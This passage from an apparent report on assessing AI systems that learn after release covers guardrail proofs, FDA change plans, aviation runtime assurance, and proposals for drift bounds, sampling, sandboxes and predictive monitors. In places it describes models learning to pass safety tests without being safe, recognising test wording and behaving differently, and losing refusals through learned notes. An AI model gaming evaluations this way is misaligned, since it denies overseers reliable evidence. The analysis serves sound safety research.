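With c = 0.9, at most 0.5% of an initial difference remains after 50 updates. This makes the system much easier to predict, but the effect of each lesson fades just as quickly unless the system encounters it again, which makes a memory much less useful. Xie enforces a contraction bound in SoftModel, but only on loops inside the network, not on the learning process as a whole.

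### What the NIST proof establishes

Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published a proof about guardrails, the rules and filters that stop an AI system from producing forbidden content. The proof establishes a much narrower result than the one NIST announced in June 2026, which was that no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt.

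Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, represents a guardrail as a checker that accepts a statement only if it comes with a valid proof. The argument adapts Gregory Chaitin's version of Gödel's incompleteness theorem:

1. Take a forbidden prompt x and the statement "every program that outputs x is longer than n".
2. Write a program that searches through forbidden prompts and possible proofs until the checker accepts this statement for some prompt, and then outputs that prompt.
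3. If n is large, the search program is itself shorter than n. Its output would then make the accepted statement false.
4. The checker can therefore never accept the statement, although it is true of infinitely many forbidden prompts.

The checker cannot verify a particular fact about the length of programs, but a filter can block a prompt without knowing the shortest program that would write it. The search in step 2 even assumes some way to tell which prompts are forbidden. A guardrail that blocked every prompt would withstand all attacks, though the product would be useless. A sound impossibility result would therefore have to require that the guardrail let legitimate requests through, and Vassilev's theorem has no such condition.

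The guardrails in the proof stay fixed, so it doesn't cover learning either. It doesn't show how many harmful prompts would get past a real guardrail or how hard they would be to find.

NIST advises developers to keep searching for new attacks, update guardrails against them, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when one succeeds. A large public competition cited by Vassilev, in which attacks on AI agents succeeded almost every time, supports this advice independently of the theorem. When the deployed system is also learning, both the system and its guardrails keep changing. A revised guardrail can block legitimate requests or open a new gap, so it needs its own test and its own share of the error budget.

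## How medicine and aviation certify systems that learn

A regulator can approve a changing product as it stands, which certifies a snapshot, or approve a way of changing it, which comes closer to certifying the update rule. Medical and aviation regulators faced this choice before anyone sold AI assistants with memory. In the United States, the medical regulator now approves some changes before the manufacturer makes them, while the aviation regulator still expects to examine every version.

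### Locked and adaptive algorithms

In medicine, a *locked* algorithm gives the same answer to the same input until its manufacturer releases a new version, while an *adaptive* one keeps changing in use. Boris Babic and colleagues described the regulator's difficulty in *Science* in 2019. If the regulator authorises only a locked version, the manufacturer needs new authorisation for every improvement, and patients get the older version in the meantime. If it authorises an adaptive one, hospitals will soon be using a version that nobody reviewed.

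Babic and colleagues thought regulators should spend less effort on planning for future changes and more on monitoring risk continuously. Locked algorithms need monitoring too, because their accuracy can fall when a hospital buys new scanners or starts to see different patients.

Monitoring requires a measure of safety. Kerstin Vokinger and colleagues (2021), cited in *Beyond P-Values* (2026), criticize official guidance for not specifying one. *Beyond P-Values* suggests tracking three things: calibration (for example, whether patients given a 70% chance of a disease have it about 70% of the time), the risk of very bad outcomes, and how much worse the device's decisions are, in total, than the best ones available. Regulators would set limits and review a device more often as it approached them. All three measures depend on learning what was actually wrong with each patient, which can take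 months.

### The three parts of a change plan

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) put more weight on advance planning. A manufacturer normally needs a new authorisation before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. In 2019 the FDA proposed letting manufacturers describe such changes in the original application and make them later without applying again. Congress gave these *predetermined change plans* a legal basis in December 2022. (The FDA's own term is "predetermined change control plan".)

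According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), which the FDA reissued in August 2025, a plan has three parts:

1. The *description of modifications* lists the specific changes and the performance that each must reach. *Regulating radiology AI medical devices that evolve in their lifecycle* (2024) gives examples: compatibility with new equipment, a retrained model or a different architecture, and slight changes to the intended use.
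2. The *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will manage data, retrain the model, test the result and release the update. It includes the pass marks. The test data must be new to the model and should generally come from different sites than the training data.
3. The *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the planned changes and explains how the tests in the protocol address those risks.

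The FDA reviews each listed change along with the device, and its approval covers only those changes, subject to conditions. A manufacturer may decide against an update, but releasing one without following the protocol generally makes the device unlawful to sell, and the FDA can respond with a seizure or an injunction.

Another rule limits drift from one product to the next. Many devices reach the US market because their makers show that they are substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. If the older device has changed under a plan, the maker of the new device must compare it with the older one as it was before those changes. Otherwise, changes that the FDA never tested could become the standard for the next device.

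The guidance also recommends telling users that a device has a plan, that updates may change its performance, and what has changed so far. The AI assistants that gained features in November 2026 without an in-app notice would not have met this recommendation.

### One device and its second version

Fibresolve, made by IMVARIA, reads chest CT scans and indicates whether a patient is likely to have idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. Doctors can consult it before deciding whether to order an invasive test such as a biopsy. The FDA authorised the first version and a change plan for it in 2024.

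Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues (2026), some of whom work for IMVARIA, describe the first update in *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System*. The second version keeps the original image model and adds another that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity. If any of those details are missing, the software falls back on the first version.

The plan required the new version to meet the same fixed targets as the first version, with *sensitivity* (the share of patients with the disease that it identifies) above 30% and *specificity* (the share of patients without the disease that it correctly rules out) above 80%. Testing also had to show that the new version was no more than 10 percentage points worse than the first on either measure. Both versions read the scans of the same 300 patients. The table gives patient numbers calculated from the published percentages.

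| | Version 1 | Version 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Correctly identified, of 83 with the disease | 34 | 37 |
| Correctly ruled out, of 217 without it | 188 | 191 |

The second version passed. The two versions gave different results for only ten patients, and the totals imply that the second was right about eight of them. If the versions were equally good, a split at least that uneven would happen about 11% of the time, so the improvement may be luck. The plan required only evidence against a serious decline, not an improvement.

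By a rough calculation, a version that missed four more of the 83 patients could still have passed the comparison with version 1. If later versions only had to match their immediate predecessors, such losses could add up. The fixed targets prevent this. With 83 patients, a device has to identify about 33 to show convincingly that its true sensitivity is above 30%, so a version that missed four more would have failed. Developers of AI assistants could also combine a comparison with a fixed minimum, with little effort.

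The test patients are a weaker point. They had already been used to test the first version, and their records date from 2005 to 2018. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues acknowledge that this was not an independent validation, but argue, reasonably, that it is far more efficient than a new clinical study for every update. Reusing the set once does little harm, but as with any update gate, each further use makes it less informative. Old scans also can't show how the device performs on the patients and scanners of 2026. Live monitoring could show this, but slowly, because the median patient in this group waited 213 days from first assessment to final diagnosis.

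Fibresolve also didn't learn from use. IMVARIA trained the new component on the same collection of patients as the first version, and people chose, tested and released the change. Fibresolve is an example of approving a change in advance rather than approving a system that learns on its own.

### How many devices have plans

Few manufacturers use change plans for their AI devices, although published counts differ. *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) reports that Patryk Dabek and colleagues found plans for 43 of the 794 AI devices (5.4%) that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. *Machine Learning-Enabled Medical Devices Authorized by the US Food and Drug Administration* reports plans for 28 of 168 devices (16.7%) in 2024 alone. If both counts were right, only 15 devices would have received plans in 2023 and 2025 combined, which seems unlikely because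 the FDA finalised its guidance in between. The researchers probably identified AI devices or plans differently.

Outsiders can't always see what a plan permits. Dabek and colleagues searched the public record of 43 plans for a list of changes, a protocol, an impact assessment and a scheme for notifying users, and found all four for 72% of them.

The FDA's guidance explicitly covers devices whose software updates the model automatically, a process the FDA calls "continuous learning". It isn't clear that any authorised device does this, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) notes that most current AI devices use fixed algorithms. A legal route for self-updating medical devices exists, but no public example shows how well it works.

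### Learner plates for medical AI

The UK may go further towards supervising AI in use. In 2025 the Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) set up an independent commission to advise on AI in healthcare, whose recommendations appeared on 10 September 2026 as MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). MHRA's accompanying announcement, *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026), compares the main proposal to the L-plates that learner drivers in Britain must display. A new AI model would start work under close supervision and tight restrictions, and the MHRA would authorise it more fully if it proved safe and effective with real patients.

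The comparison with drivers suits a new model whose behaviour in hospitals is still unknown. It is less well suited to a system that keeps learning, because a driver who passes the test usually drives much the same way a year later. The commission therefore also recommends monitoring AI devices for as long as they are in use.

The commission expects that identifying and checking changes before release will become "more difficult and impractical" as devices become more adaptive, as quoted in HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility*. Yet it also wants the MHRA to provide clear ways of authorising changes in advance, and the law firm Mills & Reeve reports that draft UK legislation includes requirements for change plans. The commission's two positions are compatible if plans cover the changes a manufacturer can predict and monitoring covers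 the rest. Monitoring is much harder, and hospitals would share that work with manufacturers. The recommendations are advisory, and the government has yet to respond formally.

### Learned and learning AI in aviation

The US Federal Aviation Administration's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance*, published in July 2024, distinguishes *learned* AI, which is trained before use and stays fixed in operation, from *learning* AI, which keeps changing in operation. A manufacturer may use data from flights to train a better version of a learned system, but each new version needs its own safety assurance. The time this takes limits how often the manufacturer can update the system.

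By this definition, Cursor's Composer was learned AI that was updated very often, because its weights stayed fixed between checkpoints. An assistant that writes its own notes is closer to learning AI. Its weights never change, but the mechanism that changes its behaviour is part of the system in use.

The FAA says it is not possible to qualify each version of learning AI, so the safety case has to cover the learning itself. It says active monitoring and recurrent certification may be required, which might need new regulations. But it gives this work a lower priority and expects it to stay in early research until at least mid-2027. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency's 2024 guidance on machine learning covers models that developers train beforehand and freeze at approval, but not learning in operation.

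Even frozen neural networks are hard to certify for aviation. Engineers normally break down an aircraft's requirements into those for each system and then each component, and show how every part of the design serves a requirement above it. Nobody can do this for the thousands or millions of weights in a network. The FAA thinks agreed methods for the most safety-critical learned systems might be possible three to five years after the roadmap. It wants companies to start with functions whose failure would have minor consequences, and with small drones and experimental aircraft, before moving on to passenger flights.

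The FAA also insists that responsibility lies with the designer, never with the AI. A company would therefore normally have to answer for behaviour its system learned after deployment.

### A fixed monitor and a backup

*Runtime assurance* allows the use of a system that nobody can fully verify. A monitor checks the system's outputs during operation. If an output would cross a safety limit, the monitor blocks it or hands control to a simpler backup that engineers have verified. This suits learning systems because the monitor and the backup can stay fixed while the main system changes. If they always work in time, the aircraft stays within its limits no matter what the main system has learned, and no one has to examine every state it could reach.

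That is a demanding condition, and the FAA treats runtime assurance for AI as a research question. In its roadmap, the FAA asks how engineers can know that the monitor is correct and how much they can trust the backup. It also asks why a backup that is guaranteed to be safe isn't in charge all the time. The usual answer is that the backup performs worse. For instance, it may fly a less efficient route or handle fewer situations. But if it can't handle the emergency that made the main system fail, it offers little protection.

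NASA tested an adaptive flight controller on a modified F-15 in the 2000s. A neural network adjusted the controls during flight, and the aircraft kept its conventional control system as a backup. In one set of flights, engineers simulated a jammed tail surface. John Bosworth and Peggy Williams-Hayes reported in 2007 that adaptation generally improved the aircraft's response in pitch, the up-and-down movement of the nose. But it also made the aircraft tend to oscillate in roll as the pilot tried to correct it, a problem that a monitor checking only pitch would have missed.

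### What carries over to general-purpose agents

Advance approval was workable for Fibresolve because the device answers one question, doctors eventually find out the right answer, and there was only one new version to test. Programmers, by contrast, may ask CodeBot for anything from a spelling correction to a payment system, so no set of 300 cases could represent its work. Some requests come with a test that shows whether the code runs, but not whether it is secure or whether CodeBot should have refused. CodeBot would also have far more versions to test, since two years at Cursor's fastest pace would produce about 3,500 checkpoints. If each customer's CodeBot keeps its own notes, there are at least as many versions as customers.

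Medical regulators have not solved this problem for general-purpose models either. By April 2026 the FDA had authorised more than 1,250 AI devices, none of which used generative AI, according to *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*. One difficulty is marking open-ended answers. Developers often use a second language model as the judge, and *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026) points out that the FDA's guidance on change plans sets no standard for how accurate such a judge must be. In a 2026 discussion paper, the FDA asks how to evaluate an AI supervisor but doesn't settle what evidence an update needs if an AI judge selected it. *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* proposes an independent clinical evaluation of every such update. This would be safer, but it would remove most of the speed that makes automatic learning attractive.

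A medical change plan guards against a device getting worse at its job. If Fibresolve became much better at finding lung disease, nobody would need protection from the improvement. But some improvements to CodeBot would be dangerous. An update that doubled its success at exploiting software flaws would pass every test for decline, and adding more tests of that kind wouldn't help. A change plan for a general-purpose agent would therefore need upper limits on hazardous abilities as well as minimum scores for useful ones. The FDA's guidance offers no model for such upper limits.

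Shared retraining, such as Cursor did with Composer, is probably the best candidate for a change plan because one version serves everyone, the procedure is the same each time, and the developer can keep the old weights. A plan could specify which data the developer may train on, which tests of coding, refusals and hazardous abilities each checkpoint must pass, and when to restore an earlier version. Private notes are much harder to cover because users supply the content. The developer could list the kinds of notes that are allowed, such as project conventions, and exclude others, such as passwords or instructions to skip security checks. But the coding agent that lost many of its refusals after harmless work had only written down strategies for fixing bugs, which any such list would allow.

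Runtime assurance transfers better to an agent's actions than to its answers. A fixed monitor could stop CodeBot from deleting a customer's database, whatever CodeBot had learned. The backup is simpler than an aircraft's because a coding agent can usually stop, although stopping halfway through a database transfer could do damage. Limits on answers are harder to define because the same exploit code can serve a legitimate security test or an attack, and a monitor that checks only the code can't distinguish the two.

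## Proposals for assessing a system while it learns

CodeBot's developer has to decide when to test it again, because learning something new does not trigger a review the way submitting a new version of a medical device to a regulator does. Researchers have suggested testing after every update, at fixed intervals, or whenever the system has changed by more than a set amount. Another proposal is to simulate many histories of use before release to see how the system might change.

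### Testing after every update

The most thorough option is to require every change to pass an update gate. The gate needs the changed version, a saved earlier version, a set of tasks and a pass mark. *RADE* (Abbas, Hassani and Awad, 2026), a framework for running language-model systems safely and economically, recommends using both a fixed set of tasks, to reveal whether something that used to work has broken, and a set that is new each time and differs from earlier use.

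*ContinualDrive* (2026), a benchmark for self-driving software, compares each new set of weights with the version that the sequence started from. Like Fibresolve's fixed targets, this prevents small losses from adding up unnoticed. The benchmark also counts the individual driving cases that got worse, which an average can hide. It repeats the training with a different random seed to help distinguish losses caused by the order of the lessons from those caused by chance in a single run.

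Frequent tests can reveal short-lived problems. *Continual evaluation for lifelong learning* (2022) tested neural networks after every training step instead of once per task. It found a "stability gap", in which performance on earlier tasks drops sharply when a network starts a new task, then recovers. The paper recommends testing after every step where possible, especially in safety-critical uses, although the computing time for testing grows with the number of steps.

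Whether a developer can afford to test every version depends on how many there are. In *What happens after we solve continual learning?*, a set of slides from February 2026, Chan argues that current tests are too expensive to run continually. Chan imagines a model for each of the 500 largest US companies, updated every minute, and personal assistants for half the world's adults. If a test has 1,000 tasks at $0.10 each and each personal assistant changes once a day, testing every version would cost $100 per assistant per day.

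| System | Versions a year | Cost of testing them all |
|---|---|---|
| One shared model, updated every five hours | 1,752 | $175,200 |
| 500 company models, updated every minute | 263 million | $26 billion |
| 3 billion personal assistants, updated daily | 1.1 trillion | $110 trillion |

The first row shows the cost at Cursor's fastest pace, which would be small for a company of that size. The cost in the last row is roughly the annual output of the world economy. The assumed $0.10 suits tasks that a program can mark. Tests in which biologists or security experts question the system cost far more and would take more than five hours. Pacchiardi and colleagues consider it ideal to test after every update, but infeasible for general-purpose systems that learn often and separately for each user.

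A strict gate can also look safe because it has stopped the system from learning. *When Validation Stops Learning* (2026) points out that a gate that accepts nothing lets through no harmful updates. Suppose CodeBot proposes 60 useful updates and 10 harmful ones. One gate accepts 50 useful updates and 1 harmful one, while another accepts 5 useful updates and no harmful ones. The second gate has the better safety record, but CodeBot hardly improves with it. To notice this, evaluators have to test the rejected updates too. They also have to keep those results away from the learning system. The DoppelVet experiments did count the safe updates that passed the gate.

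### Testing at fixed intervals

If every user has a different version of the system, the developer can test a sample of versions every few weeks or months. This requires a set of tasks, a decision about how much drift is tolerable, and permission to copy the users' memory stores.

Suppose that 1% of users have a CodeBot that has drifted dangerously. The smallest random sample with a 95% chance of including at least one of them is 299 users, because the chance of missing them all is then 0.99²⁹⁹, or just under 5%. Testing each sampled user's CodeBot on 1,000 tasks, at $0.10 a task, would cost about $30,000 per round.

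The time between rounds depends on how fast the system changes. Suppose CodeBot's score on exploit-writing tasks rises by 2 points a month in the drifted versions, and the developer can tolerate a rise of 6 points. Then

2 × (interval + testing time) < 6

so the interval and the testing time together must stay under three months. Testing time counts because users' assistants go on learning while evaluators work on the copies. If a round takes a month, the next set of copies is due less than two months after the last. That means at least six rounds a year, or about $180,000, which is roughly what it would cost to test one shared model after all 1,752 of its updates.

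Evaluators may sample a drifted version and still fail to recognise it. With 1,000 tasks, a score near 50% has a standard error of about 1.6 points. If the evaluators know the release score precisely and raise an alarm at 4 points above it, they will catch a version whose score has risen by 6 points about 90% of the time, so they must sample 332 users instead of 299. About two unchanged versions per round will also set off the alarm by chance and need a second test.

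Smaller changes are much harder to detect. In the longest run by Zhao and colleagues, an agent using Qwen3-32B learned from harmless web tasks for more than 800 steps, and its success rate on harmful tasks rose from about 52% to just over 55%. An evaluator who tested only at the start and the end would need about 4,300 tasks each time for an 80% chance of finding a 3-point difference statistically significant. Repeated tests during the run help because they can show a trend.

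Rare drift is expensive to find by sampling. If one user in 10,000 has a dangerous version, the sample must include almost 30,000 users and costs $3 million. Drug regulators have the same difficulty with rare side effects, so they collect reports from doctors and patients after approving a drug. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest similar reporting channels for AI. These would work for changes that users easily notice, such as flattery, but not for a less visible improvement in the system's ability to write exploits.

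The calculation also assumes steady change, so an interval chosen for a rise of 2 points a month does not protect against sudden changes, such as the effect of a newly installed skill or the collapse of the simulated customer-service agent.

Privacy may be the hardest problem for this method, because the sample is random only if almost everyone agrees to take part, and people who use CodeBot to attack others are unlikely to volunteer. The developer could test copies on its own servers and publish only the scores. Outside evaluators would then not see the memories, but the public would have to trust the developer's results.

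### Testing when drift passes a bound

Barez suggests *drift bounds* in the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative article that introduced CodeBot. The deployed system would have to stay within a measurable distance of the version that evaluators tested, and would be evaluated again if it drifted further. The developer would need a cheap measurement that can run often and a full set of tests to run when the system crosses the bound. This saves money if most versions hardly change.

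Abbas and colleagues propose a simple measurement of the drift between one version and the next:

D = Pr[gₜ(x) ≠ gₜ₊₁(x)]

Here x is a request, and g is the kind of outcome it leads to, such as answering, declining, passing the request to a person or taking an action. If 30 requests in a fixed set of 1,000 lead to a different kind of outcome after an update, D is 3%. Some of those changes may be improvements, so the comparison only identifies which requests someone should inspect.

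As Abbas and colleagues acknowledge, D can't detect a change in the content of an answer. That is a serious weakness for tracking capability. If CodeBot used to answer a request with an exploit that failed and now answers with one that works, D is zero. Abbas and colleagues recommend also scoring the answers for correctness, which makes the measurement more expensive.

Random variation can make two runs of the same version disagree. If CodeBot refuses a certain request 90% of the time, two runs will disagree about it 18% of the time. The developer therefore has to compare the tested snapshot with itself first, and set the bound above the rate of disagreement this shows. Small changes can also accumulate. If D between consecutive versions is 1% for each of 50 updates, the system might be back where it started, or up to half of its outcomes might have changed. Barez's proposal avoids this uncertainty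 by requiring each version to be compared with the tested snapshot.

The amount by which the weights or notes have changed is a poor guide to behaviour, as the In-Cell Learning experiments showed for weights. Measuring it would take even less compute, though, because it doesn't require running any requests.

Chan lists some tests of behaviour that need fewer resources. *Probes* are small classifiers that read a model's internal activity, and the slides describe them as about as accurate as classifiers built from language models, with a fraction of the computation. *Metamorphic testing* compares answers to related requests, so testers don't need to know the right answer. For example, a self-driving car should obey traffic laws in the same way by day and by night, even if the laws have changed. CodeBot should refuse a request for malware whether the user is polite or rude. Chan notes that researchers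 have not yet applied these methods to continual learning, and doubts that they would be enough.

Drift bounds work best as an addition to testing at fixed intervals. They can catch a sudden change between tests, but they rely on a lightweight measurement that may miss changes the scheduled tests can catch.

### When the system learns from its tests

Testing a learning system can change it. Barez warns that a model tested continuously may learn to pass the tests rather than to be safe. Chan adds that this is especially likely if feedback from the tests is included, even unintentionally, in what the system learns from.

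Testing a frozen copy, as Lin and colleagues did in the trading experiments, prevents most of this. A developer can do the same with a saved set of weights. Some information still leaks if the developer repeatedly uses the results to decide which updates to keep.

A copy can still recognise a test from its wording, as in Barez's thought experiment. Metamorphic testing can partly check for this. Evaluators send the same harmful request twice, once worded like a formal assessment and once like a message from a hurried programmer, and track whether the gap between the two refusal rates grows. This check depends on how well evaluators can imitate ordinary users, so it would be better to use real users' requests, with their permission.

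### Simulating histories before release

All the methods so far find drift after it has happened. Pacchiardi and colleagues propose exploring it in advance, in what they call *trajectory elicitation sandboxes*. Evaluators would:

1. Start many copies of the system from the snapshot that the developer plans to release, and run them in parallel over many sessions.
2. Give them experience of three kinds. Evaluators write some of the inputs, including attacks. Simulated users supply others and react to the system's answers. In some histories, the system chooses what to do next.
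3. Provide feedback from fixed rules, simulated people or the system's own reflection, and let the system learn from it in every way it would in the product.
4. Pause learning at regular intervals and test capabilities and propensities. The results form the system's *behavioural profile* at that point.
5. Resume learning, and repeat until each history ends.

The profiles would show how often ordinary use leads to a dangerous version of the system and how much effort an attacker would need to produce one. They might also show whether an ability levels off or keeps growing. Developers already fine-tune models before release to see what misuse could bring out, but Pacchiardi and colleagues argue that this method ignores the particular experiences a deployed system will have.

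A sandbox for CodeBot might simulate 300 users for a year each, pausing each simulation 12 times to run a test. At $100 per test, the tests would cost $360,000. If each user made 5,000 requests at $0.10 each, the simulated use would add $150,000. A large developer could easily pay half a million dollars per release, but time could be a tighter limit. If each request takes a minute, one user's year of requests would take three and a half days to simulate. A year of jobs that each take hours would take months.

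The main doubt is whether simulated histories resemble real ones. The forum post *How might continual learning affect safety and alignment?* raises this doubt about artificial memory stores. Replaying the records of real users would help only partly, because if the simulated CodeBot answered differently from the original, the real user's next message might no longer make sense. A system that chooses its own tasks might also choose differently if it recognised the sandbox.

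The forum post says companies may give up on realistic memories and test the system without them. It cautiously suggests that this would be enough for systems whose learning is stored as text and sufficiently bounded. The coding agent that lost many of its refusals after ordinary bug fixes is a reason for less optimism, because a test without its notes would have missed the change completely.

### Forecasting where a system is heading

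The second half of the scheme uses the simulated histories to train a *predictive monitor*. Each training example combines the system's state at one moment, the interactions that followed, and the profile evaluators measured afterwards. The trained monitor forecasts a deployed system's profile from its current state and the inputs it is about to receive. It might estimate, for instance, that a CodeBot with 40 notes on network security, whose user has just started testing a bank's defences, has an 8% chance of passing the limit on exploit-writing within 20 sessions. The developer could then test that copy early or pause its learning.

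The forecasts should be calibrated, so that about 8% of the systems given an 8% chance of passing the limit pass it. Pacchiardi and colleagues also want the monitor to report when a system is becoming harder to predict or when someone seems to be manipulating it. Long-range forecasts are harder because the system's answers affect what users ask next, so the monitor has to predict both the answers and the questions. Forecasting could fail altogether if small early differences lead to very different behavior later, or if the system tends toward a state that the monitor has never observed.

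Nobody appears to have published the complete scheme, though researchers have built parts of it. Lin and colleagues' benchmark includes the pauses and the frozen copies, but it tests trading skills over five updates and does not train a monitor. Zhao and colleagues tested safety at intervals over hundreds of steps but did not forecast it either. Pacchiardi and colleagues cite a statistical model by Eric Bigelow and colleagues that predicts how a language model's behaviour changes as evidence accumulates within one session.

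A related method forecasts the behaviour of models that don't learn in use. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) trains a "Behavior Forecaster" on records of a reasoning model, which works through a problem in text before answering. For each training prompt, the researchers run the model repeatedly to measure some property of its behaviour. The forecaster learns to predict that property from a single piece of reasoning, so only training requires repeated runs. A monitor for learning systems could also save money by avoiding repeated runs after training, but its training data would have to cover changes in the system as well as differences between prompts.

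Rare failures would make those data hard to collect. If 1% of histories end badly, 300 of them contain about three bad outcomes, too few to learn from. Evaluators could add histories designed to go wrong, but unless they corrected for the excess, the monitor would overestimate the risk to ordinary users.

### Logs and rollback

All the methods above need a way to respond when a test fails. Barez suggests that regulators should require detailed logs of what a system learned during deployment. A useful entry for CodeBot would give the time, the change, the experience that prompted it and any test results. An investigator could then check whether a harmful answer came from the original training or from something CodeBot learned in March. The log can contain the exact words of a text memory. When the weights change, it can identify the training data and a saved copy of the resulting weights,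 but not what the model learned.

*Rollback* means returning to an earlier saved state. Saving copies of text takes little storage. Daily copies of a 25-kilobyte notes file add up to about 9 megabytes a year. One copy of a model the size of Thomson, with 397 billion weights at two bytes each, takes about 800 gigabytes, and 1,752 copies would take about 1,400 terabytes. A developer could keep fewer copies, but would then lose more useful learning with each rollback.

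Two of Pacchiardi and colleagues' suggestions would make rollback automatic or less necessary. *Circuit-breakers* pause or reverse learning when the monitor can no longer predict the system well. *Gated adaptation* limits how much experience a system can accumulate before someone checks it. If forecasts were reliable for 30 sessions, CodeBot would stop learning after the thirtieth until it passed new tests.

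Restoring one file may not remove a lesson that has spread. Chen and colleagues distinguish stopping a harmful event from repairing its cause. A single successful attempt proves that an attack works, but to prove that a repair works, assessors must check every place where the lesson could take effect again, including summaries, skills and other agents' copies. The log therefore needs to record the earlier notes and skills from which each new one came.

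### Keeping some parts fixed

Testing would be easier if learning could not change the parts of a system that matter most for safety. Barez proposes separating *stable* components, which hold the safety behaviour, from *plastic* ones, which learn. Chan raises the similar possibility of a core module for fundamental values that never changes. But the slides also cite research suggesting that skills depend on a broad foundation across the network, so engineers may not be able to isolate them.

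Abbas and colleagues propose updating a system's text memory more often than its weights. New facts and preferences go into the memory first, where people can correct or delete them. The developer watches how the system uses them and trains only stable patterns into the weights, at longer intervals and with thorough tests. With monthly training, CodeBot would need 12 tests of new weights a year instead of 1,752. The paper presents no experiments, and the text memory would still need its own tests between training rounds.

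An agent that keeps notes already has this separation, since its weights are stable and its notes can change. The experiments on refusals show that the separation alone gives little protection. A fixed monitor outside the agent, like those in runtime assurance, gives firmer protection because it never takes the notes as input, but it can enforce only limits that someone has been able to define.

### Checks on internal mechanisms

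Barez compares a behavioural test to a driving test for a car that then rebuilds its own engine. An inspector could check whether the brakes are still connected instead of repeating the driving test. For CodeBot, researchers would first identify the patterns of internal activity, or *features*, that produce refusals. After each batch of updates, software would check that those features still existed and still affected CodeBot's answers.

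If 50 features produced a model's refusals, checking them would be much faster than trying many prompts. It might also give earlier warning, because the mechanism could decay while the model still passed most behavioural tests. Barez argues for this in principle but says the tools don't exist yet. Current methods describe a fixed network. After an update, different features might produce the refusals, which would cause a false alarm. The check could also miss a failure if the old features survived but no longer controlled the answer.

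When an agent learns through notes, its weights don't change, so the features stay where they were. The check would have to test whether they still become active after the agent has read its notes. The UK government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) cautions in its *Technical primer* (2026) that many techniques for monitoring AI are new and that their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

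### Safety cases with an expiry date

A *safety case* is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Developers usually write one for a fixed version. Barez wants reports on learning systems to state how long their findings remain valid and what should trigger a new evaluation. Part of a safety case for CodeBot could look like this:

| Claim | Evidence | When the evidence expires |
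|---|---|---|
| Exploit-writing is less than 6 points above its level at release | latest sampling round | three months after evaluators took the copies, or when the model changes |
| CodeBot still refuses requests for malware | refusal tests on the same copies | when drift passes the bound |
| Any user's version can return to the tested snapshot | a successful trial of the rollback | when CodeBot gains a new place to store lessons |

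If a claim expired before new evidence arrived, the developer would have to pause learning or restore a version that the existing evidence covers. Without such a rule, the expiry date would have no effect.

Outsiders could check the claims. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (September 2026) proposes that independent evaluators with employee-like access to AI companies try to verify or falsify the companies' safety claims and publish the results. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (September 2026) recommends continuous assessment, detailed public reports at least every quarter and a clear procedure for raising urgent concerns. Both focus on risks inside the companies, such as those from AI agents that work for the developer. The same access would let evaluators inspect update logs and choose which users' copies to test, so they would have less need to trust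 the developer's own scores. If the tests were also quarterly, quarterly reports would be too slow for the first claim in the table, because three months would pass before evaluators could finish testing.

### The case for readable memory

Many of these difficulties would shrink if systems stored what they learned as a limited amount of readable text. *Angles of attack for continual learning safety*, a later post in the same forum series, prioritizes memories that people can interpret and updates that they can reverse. It cites Claude Code, which keeps editable notes, as the example to follow.

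A size limit on memory makes it easier to construct full memory stores for a sandbox. Users can remove private details before they share a copy with evaluators. If a system has written down how to recognise a test, an auditor can find the note. A filter can check what the system kept as well as what it read. Storing memories as plain text isn't enough, however. According to the post, it also matters whether people can see how the system retrieves a memory, whether they can detach the memory from the model, and whether the system mentions a memory in its written reasoning when it uses one. Even then, auditors would have to test the system's behaviour.

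A company that offered only readable memory would lose business if weight changes made assistants much better at ordinary work, or gave them an ability that customers wanted and memory couldn't provide. The researcher Steven Byrnes argues that inventing whole new fields of knowledge is such an ability, because an AI system could never do it through its context window alone and would need to keep changing its weights. Current experiments give little sign that weight changes have such an advantage. A text memory beat training on the open mathematical problems, though training helped a model that was too weak to do its task at all.

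*Angles of attack* suggests that text could keep its early lead. Developers will build scaffolds around text, share it between agents and read it to find bugs, so a rival method would have to be much better to be worth switching to. But a product can become less readable without any change to its weights. ChatGPT, for example, already draws on details from past chats that its users can see only in summary.

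## What developers' safety frameworks say about learning after release

Companies that build the most capable models often publish a *safety framework*, a policy on which dangerous abilities they test for and what they do when a model has them. A framework could commit a company to any of the methods above, such as testing a sample of users' copies every three months. METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, compares these policies in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. The features they share include a promise to bring out a model's full abilities during testing, conditions for halting development, and a timetable for tests, which can take place before release, during training or after release.

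For an assistant that keeps learning after release, the most important part of a safety framework is the rule for when to test again. If only a new model triggers testing, the assistant can learn for a year before anyone retests it.

Anthropic's rules are in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), whose version 3.4 took effect on 8 July. OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Preparedness Framework* is the foundation, and the *Frontier Governance Framework* (OpenAI, 2026), published on 28 May, applies parts of it to new laws in California and the EU. Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and others have their own frameworks, and their answers to the questions in this table may differ.

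| Question | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company assess a model or a whole system? | models, though its danger thresholds refer to "AI systems" | models, in some cases with tools |
| Is there a rule on memory, skills or learning in use? | no rule, and no exclusion either | no specific rule known |
| What change calls for a new assessment or an update? | the release of a "significantly more capable" model | a material change in capabilities, or a new integration that raises risk |
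| Is there a fixed interval? | a risk report every three to six months | a review of the framework itself at least every 12 months |
| Who can halt learning? | nobody by name; the chief executive and one other officer decide on deployment | company leaders decide on safeguards for deployment, with advice from an internal safety group |

### When Anthropic must reassess a model

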